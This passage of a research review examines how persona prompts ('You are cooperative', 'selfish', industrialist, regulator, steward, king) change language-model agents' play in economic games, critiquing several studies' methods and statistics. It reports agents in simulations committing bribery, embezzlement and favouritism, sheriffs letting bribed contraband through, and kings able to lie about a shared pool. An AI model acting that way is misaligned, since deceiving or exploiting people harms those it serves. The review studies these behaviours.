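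The behaviour of the disagreeable agents also looks more like obedience than self-interest. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 32 points. GPT-5 often played this way when it had no personality text. When told that it prioritised self-interest, it defected from the start and earned 14. The word "confrontational" may partly explain this, since a confrontational person might accept a loss to avoid giving way. The persona did not make GPT-5 better at pursuing its interests, even though the prompt also told it to collect as many points as possible.

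### What agreeable agents lose

The cost of cooperating depends on the partner. With the payoffs that Sakai and colleagues used, a player who makes the same choice in all ten rounds earns these totals:

| Partner | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | 15 on average | 30 on average |
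| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 |

An agent that always cooperates does well with the two partners that retaliate and badly with the other three. The constant defector gains the most from it, earning 50 points instead of the 10 it would get from another defector. When Sakai and colleagues set GPT-4o's agreeableness to 5, it cooperated more with the constant defector and the random player than under any other personality, and it earned the least. GPT-5 at the same setting was more careful and lost less, so the instruction to be highly cooperative did not stop it from taking its partner's behavior into account.

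Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, also found that agents with more cooperative personalities scored lower, using the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences. Agents running on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas in every pairing of types. The preference for "Feeling" (harmony) or "Thinking" (detached analysis) mattered most. Feeling agents cooperated 76.4% of the time and averaged 41.2 points, while Thinking agents cooperated 21.7% of the time and averaged 45.5.

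The Feeling agents cooperated 55 percentage points more often than the Thinking agents but scored only about 4 points lower. They lost heavily to some of the Thinking types but did well with one another, since two players who cooperate throughout a 20-round game earn 60 points each, while two who defect throughout earn 20 each. In a further simulation, Qiu placed 50 agents in a network where a few had far more connections than the rest. Changing the personalities of these few, about a tenth of the population, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

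### "You are cooperative" in a police interrogation

Han and colleagues tested the one-line personas "You are cooperative" and "You are selfish" in 10,000 ten-round games, using five commercial models, five languages and ten payoff scales. In each game, two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation, and neither knew the other's persona. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. At the standard scale, each suspect received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that suspect received 0 and the other received 10.

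The table gives the role effect of the cooperative persona compared with the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

When all the penalties were small, all five models cooperated less when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish. With larger penalties, the personas had the intended effect in Claude and Gemini, no clear effect in GPT, and still the opposite effect in Qwen and Grok. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time when told it was cooperative and 79.8% of the time when told it was selfish.

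Han and colleagues suggest that the story may have misled the models. A suspect who "cooperates" in an interrogation usually helps the police, which here means betraying the other suspect. The choices were called Option A and Option B, so the labels did not show which one was cooperative. If Qwen took "You are cooperative" to mean that it should help the police, the experiment counted its obedience to the persona as defection. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely reading, but they did not test it and make no claim about the cause.

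The hypothesis also doesn't explain why selfish agents cooperated so often, when betrayal would always have lowered their own penalty. Qwen's 79.8% cooperation rate makes sense only if the model treated "selfish" as the opposite of "cooperative", and therefore as a reason not to help the police.

It is also unclear why the size of the penalties should matter when the meaning of "cooperative" in the story stays the same. Elsewhere in their discussion, Han and colleagues offer a possible answer, which is that rescaling the numbers may change how heavily models weigh them against the story and the persona. Perhaps a model that sees penalties of 0.02 and 0.06 relies on the story, while one that sees 20 and 60 works out who gets hurt. This would fit the results for Claude, Gemini and GPT, but it is a guess based on Han and colleagues' own guess.

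A flaw in the prompts may also have contributed. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. If an agent read the numbers as rewards, option B would give it 10 instead of 6 when the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 when the other player chose B. A selfish agent should therefore choose B, which the experiment counted as cooperation. A cooperative agent should choose A, because two players who both choose A get 12 in total, more than any other combination. The persona effect would then be reversed even if both agents had understood their personas.

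If the personas had no effect in three of the five languages, the other two could lower the overall effect by at most 40 percentage points. That might account for much of Grok's result at the larger scales, but not for Qwen's, which must have been reversed in other languages too.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Han and colleagues propose removing the crime story while keeping the payoffs. A researcher could also keep the story and replace "You are cooperative" with a line saying the agent cares about the other suspect. If misreading was the problem, either change should make the personas work in the intended direction.

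The results are already relevant to the difference between a command and an identity. Claude was 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected, while Qwen was about 10 percentage points less likely to. Claude made the same choice in all ten rounds in 8.6% of its games, compared with 60.4% for Qwen. Qwen's behaviour looks like obedience to a command that it may have misunderstood.

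### How the effect varies between games

In a trust game, one player can send points to another, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to send back. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had three chatbots play this game between November 2023 and January 2024, either with no persona or with instructions to play as a selfish or unselfish person. In the one-shot version, Claude sent 20% of its points when instructed to be selfish and 87% when instructed to be unselfish. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% and 73%. The share sent by Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, rose much less, from about 49% to 66%.

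Ou and colleagues compared the chatbots with 82 women tested in earlier research, classing the women as selfish or unselfish by how much they had given in a dictator game. The unselfish women sent about 17 percentage points more than the selfish ones, the same gap as Bard's. When returning points, selfish women gave back 18% and unselfish women 20%, while selfish Claude returned nothing and the unselfish chatbots returned between 37% and 50%. A persona can therefore produce a much bigger difference than the human trait it names. This fits better with the model acting out the word "selfish" than with it imitating a typical selfish person.

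In repeated games, the women also adjusted what they sent when the other player returned more or less, and selfish and unselfish senders did so by about the same amount. The chatbots mostly failed to adjust to their partners, although ChatGPT-4 did so somewhat more consistently when it had a persona.

Ou and colleagues estimate that changing the persona altered the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. That ratio probably does not generalise, because in Han and colleagues' experiment the choice of model determined whether the persona had its intended effect or the opposite. The chatbots' answers in Ou and colleagues' study were also unstable. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20% in the one-shot game, 66% in the first round of a repeated game, and 18% when the repeated game could end early. Each request also asked a chatbot to play both sides of many games,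 so it may have been writing a plausible table of results instead of making separate decisions.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four models and 14 personas in several games. The personas described demographics or occupations, such as a male decision-maker or a mathematician, rather than personality traits. In a public goods game, personas produced statistically significant changes in 12.5% of comparisons. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Personas significantly changed the responder's behaviour in 51.8% of comparisons in that game. Occupations changed behaviour more often than other descriptions.

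These percentages measure how often an effect was detectable, not how large it was. Some of the models hardly varied, so even a small change counts as significant. Without a persona, for instance, GPT-4o would accept an offer of $1 in all 100 of its ultimatum games. The results still suggest that a persona with no visible effect in a public goods game may have one elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also found that switching from open answers to multiple choice changed the models' decisions in 55% of comparisons, more often than the personas did.

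Richer personas do not necessarily have stronger effects. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 characters with names, ages and short histories, including a charming man who always looks for profit and an unemployed man in debt. Agents running on four small open models played these characters in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, talking with their partner in Portuguese before each choice. Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Agents running on two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most games, whichever character they played.

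The characters had some effect on cooperation. Leon and colleagues grouped them by personality and found that the "prosocial" and "principled" groups cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" group was the most likely to exploit its partner, even more likely than the group designed to be self-interested. But only two characters were analytical, a detached thinker and a risk-taker, and each played one game per model and setting, so the result may reflect those two characters more than analytical people in general.

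### Can a model stay selfish?

Because developers train models to be helpful, the models might not fully act out selfish roles, and some evidence supports this. Phi4 and Ministral kept splitting when playing cynics and profit-seekers, and Bard, when playing a selfish role, sent half its points to a stranger who might return nothing.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10 in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds. Before each move, an agent chose a strategy from a list, such as proposing "very greedily" or "generously". In a version corrected in October 2026, Yadav and colleagues report that agents almost always chose a strategy that matched their persona. Yet the greedy and selfless agents did not reach the outcomes expected of them,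 and the greedy ones settled for less than a greedy person would.

Yadav and colleagues suspect that agents behaved less extremely than expected because models are trained on human preferences, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. They expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% of the $10 and a greedy responder to accept no less than 60%. When two such agents meet, one has to give way or both get nothing. These pairs reached a deal in 93.7% of games, and any deal that met the responder's standard left the proposer with $4 or less. Taking $4 instead of nothing is consistent with greed. This doesn't explain why selfless agents were also less extreme than expected, so the training explanation may still be partly right.

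Other results show that models have no general inability to play selfish characters, at least over ten rounds. GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round against every partner when Sakai and colleagues set their agreeableness to 1. Phelps and Russell's competitive characters gave away 3% in the dictator game. Claude, playing a selfish character, returned nothing in the trust game after its partner sent it points.

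The two groups of results may differ because of how much the model had to infer from the prompt. Sakai and colleagues told the model that it was confrontational and offered it an option called "Defect". Leon and colleagues gave it a life story and a friendly conversation, from which it had to work out that this person would steal. If so, models follow instructions to be selfish more reliably than they infer selfishness from a character. However, the two studies also used different models, and those of Leon and colleagues were much smaller. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of prompt.

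### Do a model's answers about itself predict its play?

Researchers often check a persona by asking the model about its personality. Qiu did this with either-or questions before the games. The agents' answers matched their assigned type 95.6% of the time on Thinking versus Feeling, and that preference had a large effect on cooperation. Their answers were nearly as consistent on Judging versus Perceiving, at 88.1%, but Judging and Perceiving agents both cooperated 49.0% of the time.

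The questions therefore showed that the agents had taken on their personas, but not which personas would affect their choices. The agents' answers matched their play on Thinking versus Feeling, but this doesn't mean that one predicts the other, because the same prompt produced both. An agent that had merely read "Feeling" would give the right answer and make the friendly move. Qiu chose Llama 3.2 3B after finding that some other models exaggerated the personality types and others blurred them, so the size of the effect depends on the choice of model.

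A more informative test is whether a model's answers predict its behaviour when nobody has assigned it a personality. Sakai and colleagues' results are discouraging. Their three models had almost identical agreeableness scores, on a questionnaire that even included items about being "helpful and not selfish with others" and liking to cooperate. Yet without a persona they played quite differently. GPT-3.5-turbo often cooperated with partners that defected or chose at random, GPT-4o did so less, and GPT-5 cooperated least with the random partner. Three models are too few to establish or rule out a correlation, but scores this similar cannot explain such large differences in behaviour.

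Self-reports don't perfectly predict how people behave either. Leon and colleagues cite an experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) in which personality predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when participants played for real money, which language agents never do. A better test would take many models with different questionnaire scores, give them no persona, and check whether those that score higher on agreeableness cooperate more. The options should have neutral names so that a model cannot get the right answer by matching words.

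## Public roles: industrialist, government, activist and citizen

A public role, such as industrialist or elected government, tells an agent less directly how to behave than a trait persona does. The model has to work out what someone with that position's interests, duties and critics would do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran the fullest test of whether such roles can outweigh payoffs. Their title says that identity overrides incentives, but their results support this only in some scenarios, for some models, and on a measure that obscures much of what the agents did.

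### Four players and 53 crises

Each game has four players, who each choose between two actions. The industrialist pollutes or invests in clean production, the government regulates or does not intervene, the activist campaigns or saves its resources, and the citizen buys cheap goods or pays more for green ones. Of the 16 possible outcomes, the two that matter most are those in which all four players take the green action or all four take the harmful one.

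Manoranjan and Gaikwad built 53 scenarios, each with a set of payoffs and a matching story. In 41 of them, the green scenarios, the all-green outcome is a Nash equilibrium and the all-harmful outcome is not. In one, a carbon tax of $200 a ton wipes out the profits from pollution. In the other 12, the harmful scenarios, the reverse is true. During a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 from polluting and at most 3 from clean production, whatever the others do.

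The experiment varied whether agents received a persona, a sentence or two about their motives, and whether the story came with a table of payoffs for all 16 outcomes. Every game lasted one round, and the four agents, all running on the same model, chose without seeing one another's choices. Five repetitions of each scenario gave each condition 205 runs in the green scenarios and 60 in the harmful ones.

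The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. All are small open models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than current ones.

In the green scenarios, the groups reached an equilibrium in these shares of runs:

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 100% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
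| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |

In the harmful scenarios, they almost never did:

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 65% |
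| Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

### Did identity override incentives?

The evidence for the headline claim is in the last two columns of the second table. When the payoffs were visible, Qwen-32B never reached the harmful equilibrium with personas but reached it in 90% of runs without them. Qwen-7B showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Llama and Mistral never reached the harmful equilibrium in any condition, so personas cannot explain why they avoided it.

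The measure is also all-or-nothing. If the industrialist pollutes, the government declines to regulate and the citizen buys cheap goods, but the activist campaigns, the run counts as a failure to reach equilibrium even though three of the four agents followed the payoffs. When agents had personas and saw the payoffs in the harmful scenarios, all 240 groups across all models included both green and harmful choices, so at least one agent in each group chose the harmful action despite its persona. In one example, an industrialist played by Qwen-7B polluted after noting that doing so would earn it 15 or 14.

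In fact, the payoff table had a strong effect on agents with personas. With the payoffs hidden, they reached the green outcome in 98 of 240 runs in the harmful scenarios. With the payoffs visible, they reached it in none. If identity simply overrode incentives, showing the incentives should have made little difference. (These counts are approximate. In the green scenarios, some of the paper's counts of green outcomes exceed its counts of equilibria, which its own definitions rule out.)

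The green scenarios are a bigger problem for the abstract's claim that personas suppress payoff-aligned behaviour. The all-green outcome is an equilibrium in these scenarios, so agents that follow payoffs more closely should reach it at least as often. Yet when the payoffs were visible, removing the personas cut Qwen-32B's rate of reaching it from 74.6% to 16.6%. Over all 53 scenarios and all four models, groups that saw the payoffs reached equilibrium in 70% of runs with personas and 50% without. The claim holds for the Qwen models in the harmful scenarios but is false for the experiment as a whole.

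It is unclear why Qwen-32B did so badly. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table of 16 outcomes for four players may be too much for these models to process. Expectations could also matter. An equilibrium guarantees that the green action is best for a player only if the others take it too, so an agent that expected them to be selfish might have had reason to be selfish itself. Presenting the game as numbers, without stakeholder roles, may also have made selfish behaviour look like the right answer.

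### What the comparison leaves in place

The no-persona condition removed the persona and also told agents to choose by the payoffs. An appendix describes a further instruction to use Nash equilibrium reasoning. In the visible-payoff condition, agents were also told to identify an equilibrium directly. Qwen-32B's 90% therefore comes from agents that had no persona, saw the payoffs, and were told to look for the outcome that the experiment counted. Manoranjan and Gaikwad found that this model used strategic vocabulary only in this condition, 368 times, and took this as a sign of how it overcame its role. The model may instead have been repeating words from its instructions.

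Removing the personas also did not completely remove the roles. Whether or not agents without personas kept their role labels, they could infer their roles from the actions available to them. For example, a player that can either "Mobilize campaigns, media, and protests" or wait for a better moment can guess that it is an activist.

The harmful scenarios with hidden payoffs, where agents had only a story to go on, may offer the more informative comparison. Without personas, the groups reached the green outcome in 49 of 240 runs, or 20%, and the harmful equilibrium in only four. With personas, the green outcome rose to 41%. The increase was 10 percentage points for Qwen-7B, 17 for Qwen-32B, 18 for Llama and 37 for Mistral. This effect was more consistent across models than the headline result, though smaller than 90 points.

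Even this may not be an effect of identity alone, since all four personas include a reason to choose the green action. The industrialist is told that scandals could bring harsh regulation, the government that inaction risks future crises, the activist that silence risks losing momentum, and the citizen that green products bring "cleaner communities long-term". An agent that believed these claims could choose green by weighing costs and benefits, without asking what a person in its position ought to do. Although the personas also mention costs, a better test would describe each player's role and leave out the consequences of each action.

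The titles may have carried associations of their own. In a scenario with a 12% fall in GDP and 20% unemployment, Qwen-7B's industrialist chose clean production and cited its role as a reason to weigh sustainability and "corporate responsibility", though its persona mentions neither. This looks like the logic of appropriateness, but a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its choice.

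### What "over 99% green" counts

Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that, with personas, over 99% of equilibria were green. This percentage excludes runs that did not reach an equilibrium, which were nearly all of the runs in the harmful scenarios, so it does not mean that 99% of groups protected the environment.

With personas, the two Qwen models reached an equilibrium in 736 runs, 732 of them in green scenarios and four in harmful ones. The analysis labelled each equilibrium by the type of scenario it came from, so 99.5% were "green". The figure is this high because groups with personas usually reached equilibrium in the green scenarios and almost never in the harmful ones, as the tables above show.

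It also cannot show that personas made agents select the green equilibrium over the harmful one, because no scenario had both as equilibria. A game with both equilibria would test this.

The text also misreports the share of each model's equilibria that were harmful when personas were absent and payoffs were visible. It gives 39.6% for Qwen-7B and 88.6% for Qwen-32B, but the counts for each model give 27% and 61%. The 39.6% is the share for both models together, 93 of 235 equilibria.

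### Changing the words of a persona

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also say that they tried seven wordings of the personas, though their appendix describes only the original and five variants. One variant used longer descriptions, and another used only a role label. A third used stereotypes, such as an uncompromising activist and an executive who sees regulation as a threat. The fourth replaced the titles with near-synonyms, such as "business leader" for "industrialist". The last kept the personas but added that "payoffs should guide the final choice".

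The different wordings produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario, and as many as five in some. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that wording changes outcomes systematically, but outcomes can also vary when the same wording is repeated, and they do not report how often this happened. The test they cite found no significant difference between models in sensitivity to wording (*p* = 0.27), which does not show that the variation within each model exceeded chance.

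They also do not report results for each wording, although two of the variants address the central question. Results for the bare label would show how much a title affects behavior without a description, and results for the payoff instruction would show whether an agent can keep its identity and still follow incentives when asked to.

### What numbers do to newer models

The Qwen models reached the harmful equilibrium in most runs only when they saw the payoff table, so it matters whether such a table affects choices beyond the information it gives. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GT-HARMBENCH* on mostly newer models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. Their benchmark contains 1,535 stories about AI risks, each built on a two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The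 story describes the minister's preferences among the outcomes in words, without numbers.

Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories and measured the effect in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. Averaged over 14 models, the share of games that ended in an equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that ended in the best outcome for the two players together fell by 10.6 points.

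Models varied widely around the average. The socially best outcome became 15 to 30 points less common for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and became more common for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The payoff numbers probably added little new information. Two people who read 30 of the stories without payoffs agreed on which game was described in 26 of them, so the incentives were fairly clear from the words. Instead, the numbers seem to have led some models to treat the story as an exercise in game theory, even though the defence minister's role had not changed.

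Removing the story altogether had a much larger effect. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both players cooperated about half the time with a story and about 3% of the time when the prompt contained only a payoff table and two actions called A and B. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 98% to zero. In Chicken, the same change made almost no difference on average. Because this change removed the role, the stakes and the setting together, the experiment cannot show how much of the cooperation was due to the role.

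These results make Manoranjan and Gaikwad's visible-payoff condition harder to interpret, because a payoff table supplies information and also encourages some models to play selfishly, even when they keep a public role. This second effect would help explain why green outcomes disappeared from the harmful scenarios once agents with personas saw the table. It doesn't account for the whole 90-point shift in Qwen-32B, which also lost its persona and received instructions about equilibria. The comparison is also limited because Cobben and colleagues used two players instead of four and had the model advise a decision-maker.

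Cobben and colleagues also gave the players descriptions of institutions, at most a few sentences long. Telling them that a respected mediator had recommended the cooperative action raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, averaged over six models. This is close to telling the model what to do, much like "You are cooperative". Telling them that the other side had signed a binding contract to cooperate raised the share by only 3 points. In Chicken, the contract increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that predicted the other player would swerve often drove straight on.

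### Regulators, ministries and inspectors

Governments may want to know whether an agent becomes more impartial or more corrupt when it holds public office. No study appears to have tested this directly by changing only the agent's title, such as public servant, regulator or judge. Manoranjan and Gaikwad came close by giving the government agent a bare label, but they did not report its results separately. The other studies put agents in official positions and vary something else.

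In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, an AI developer and a user. The regulator could enforce the rules or be lenient, the developer could follow them or not, and the user could adopt the technology or refuse it. In one version, the user could make trust in the developer conditional on the regulator having a reputation for enforcement. If the user did so and the developer complied, an enforcing regulator earned a payoff of 3.5 and a lenient one earned nothing. If the user refused the technology regardless of the regulator's reputation, an enforcing regulator lost 0.5.

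Buscemi and colleagues gave some regulators a strict personality, which required verification before deployment, and others a lenient one, which let developers regulate themselves. The payoffs stayed the same. Under both personalities, the most common result was that the user refused, the developer broke the rules and the regulator let it happen. With GPT-4o, users were sometimes more trusting when the regulator had a personality. Telling the regulator to be strict therefore did not reliably make regulation work, even where the payoffs could reward strictness. A strict regulator may not have enforced the rules because it expected the user to refuse anyway.

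In ten-round games without assigned personalities, regulators played by GPT-4o mostly enforced the rules at first but did so less over time. Those played by Mistral Large enforced less at first and then recovered. Either pattern could be a response to the other players' actions, so GPT-4o's decline does not necessarily mean that its regulators were following their role less closely.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) studies corruption in a much larger simulation, where 21 to 28 agents make up a government and each plays an institution such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. It compares three stylised systems, labelled communist, socialist and federal. Another model checked the transcripts for abuses of power. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one instance of what the paper calls core corruption, such as bribery, embezzlement or favouritism.

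| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The numbers are alarming, but each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and a run counted as corrupt if the judge flagged even one passage. With roughly 150 passages per run, a judge that wrongly flagged one passage in a hundred would have marked nearly four in five honest runs as corrupt. Claude's clean record in the socialist system suggests false alarms were rarer than this, and the judge agreed reasonably well with human readers on a sample of 200 passages. Still, a government with a longer transcript has more chances to be counted as corrupt.

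S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, as long as the model is not corrupt under every system, but their table suggests the opposite. Even without the two larger Qwen models, average corruption varies more across the four remaining models (23% to 80%) than across the three systems (40% to 61%). The systems also differed in their economies, number of offices and oversight, so it is hard to say which feature made the socialist one less corrupt.

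Every agent held an office, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of holding one. The closest thing to a control is a version in which GPT-5-mini agents worked in a stock market instead of a government. S P and Kumaraguru saw similar failures there, though they give no rates. This is slight evidence that public office did not cause the failures.

*SocialGym* (2026) includes a game in which a sheriff inspects merchants' bags for contraband. Merchants may offer bribes, which the sheriff keeps if it lets the bag through. Among 1,620 bags, 85% of those with a bribe contained contraband, compared with 29% of those without. But the sheriffs inspected bags with and without bribes about equally often (53% and 55%).

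A good inspector would have taken a bribe as a warning instead of treating bribed and unbribed bags alike. The sheriffs may have missed the clue, or the money may have offset their suspicion. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-4B, did much better, inspecting 84% and 64% of the bribed bags. Bribes are legal in this game, so a sheriff who accepts one is not necessarily failing in the role. The managers in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game are similarly hard to interpret, because their title came with real powers.

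### Is choosing a persona a governance decision?

Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that assigning personas is a governance decision, because the persona determines which equilibrium a simulation produces, "independent of the underlying incentive structure". Their own data contradict the strong form of this claim. The incentives determined which equilibria were possible in each scenario, and for two of the four models, personas made no difference to whether the group reached the harmful equilibrium.

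A weaker form of the claim is well supported. Suppose a ministry uses such agents to predict how industry and the public would behave in a debt crisis. Going by the 12 harmful scenarios, about 41% of runs would have a green outcome if the ministry described the participants with personas, and about 20% if it did not. If it added a payoff table, no runs would have a green outcome, with or without personas. The ministry could report any of these results in a briefing as the model's prediction. Manoranjan and Gaikwad recommend that developers document their personas, test several configurations and avoid presenting the results as neutral forecasts. This advice is sensible, and it applies equally to the payoff table and the sentence that states the goal.

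It seems fair to call the choice of a persona governance, even though every simulation depends on its assumptions and economists do not usually use that word for choosing a utility function. A persona such as "You represent the elected government" is harder to recognise as an assumption than a utility function is, because it can pass for a plain description of who is taking part. The word also seems fair when officials act on the results or when the agents themselves have authority. Leaving out the persona doesn't avoid the decision, because the agent then relies on its default character and whatever else is in the prompt.

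Manoranjan and Gaikwad also question whether game-theoretic rationality is the right standard for simulating civic disputes, and suggest approaches based on deliberation instead. The right standard depends on what the simulation is for. If the aim is to predict behaviour, the standard should be what people in these positions do. The experiment does not compare its agents with real industrialists, governments, activists or citizens, so it shows that personas change the forecast but not whether they make it more accurate.

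## Stewards, bosses and kings in shared-resource games

A title such as "steward" or "king" can affect an agent through the model's associations with the name, advice in the prompt (such as to conserve the stock or think of the group), and powers in the game (such as the right to take more than others or to fine them). Prompts tend to combine all three because people in office usually have them all. Only the name can be changed without altering the instructions or the rules of the game. In the little evidence available, the name matters much less than the advice or the powers.

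### Why the fishermen emptied the lake

The fishing game described earlier comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. They tested models that are now long out of date, running each one 15 times, five times in each of three stories. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models never did.

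The three stories made the agents fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a pasture or factory owners on a river. The resource followed the same mathematics in each, yet the models did better as fishermen. The story changed along with the title, so the difference can't be attributed to the title alone. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing was easier to think about, because the other stories involve two quantities, such as grass and sheep.

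They traced most failures to poor foresight. When they asked models to choose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. The stronger models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other.

Piatti and colleagues then tested "universalization", the term philosophers and psychologists use for judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They added a line to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups with this line survived four months longer, and each agent harvested 29 more units.

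Along with the moral idea, the added line contained the sustainable amount, which the program had already worked out. An agent could save the lake by copying that number and ignoring the moral idea, so the result doesn't establish that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate.

Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiment with newer, small open models and found that the line still helped. They attributed the improvement mainly to the number. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Some small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sustained the resource, which only the largest models had done in Piatti and colleagues' study. Another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, including the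 advantage of larger models.

### What a steward would need to know

A steward is supposed to keep the stock from falling, but the role doesn't specify how much fish an agent can safely take. Suppose all five fishermen are stewards of a lake holding 100 tons, and each catches 15 tons in the first month, thinking this moderate. The remaining 25 tons grow back to 50. If each fisherman then catches 10 tons, the lake is empty after two months.

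This suggests that a bare "steward" or "guardian" label would have done little for most models of 2024. But a role differs from an abstract ethical prompt, so the label could still have some effect. A model told it is a steward might, for example, be more inclined to work out the safe catch before fishing.

A direct test could compare four versions of the fishing prompt, with the steward title, the safe catch, both or neither. If the title helps only when the safe catch is also given, the agents had lacked that number. If the title helps on its own, it has prompted them to work out the number or to take less as a precaution. Each agent's stated goal would have to stay the same across versions, because goals can also affect the outcome. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to an established group of four fishermen and told it to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare.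 GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though the newcomer also had not seen the earlier months in which the others had settled on their catches.

Newer models raise the opposite problem. If agents can already work out the safe catch and stick to it, a steward title can't improve their results. A useful test needs agents that know how to preserve the resource but fail to do so. A simulation with kings has many such agents.

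### Citizens, bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, built a simulation called SovSim, based on a human experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker reported in 2011. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 months. Each month they take money in multiples of $3, and whatever is left doubles, up to the limit of $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses. An agent's payoff for the month is

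(amount it takes) / 3 + (amount left by everyone) / 4.

When an agent takes another $3, it therefore gains 1 point, and all four agents, including that one, lose 0.75 points each. In a single month, a selfish agent should take all it can, but over 12 months it has a reason to preserve the pool.

There are four versions of the game:

- In the first, all four agents are citizens, who choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
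- In the second, three workers choose first. A boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- In the third, three peasants choose first, again with a $30 limit. A king then takes as much of the remainder as he likes.
- In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

Borah ran each of 11 models five times in every version. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 months.

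| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
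| All models | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

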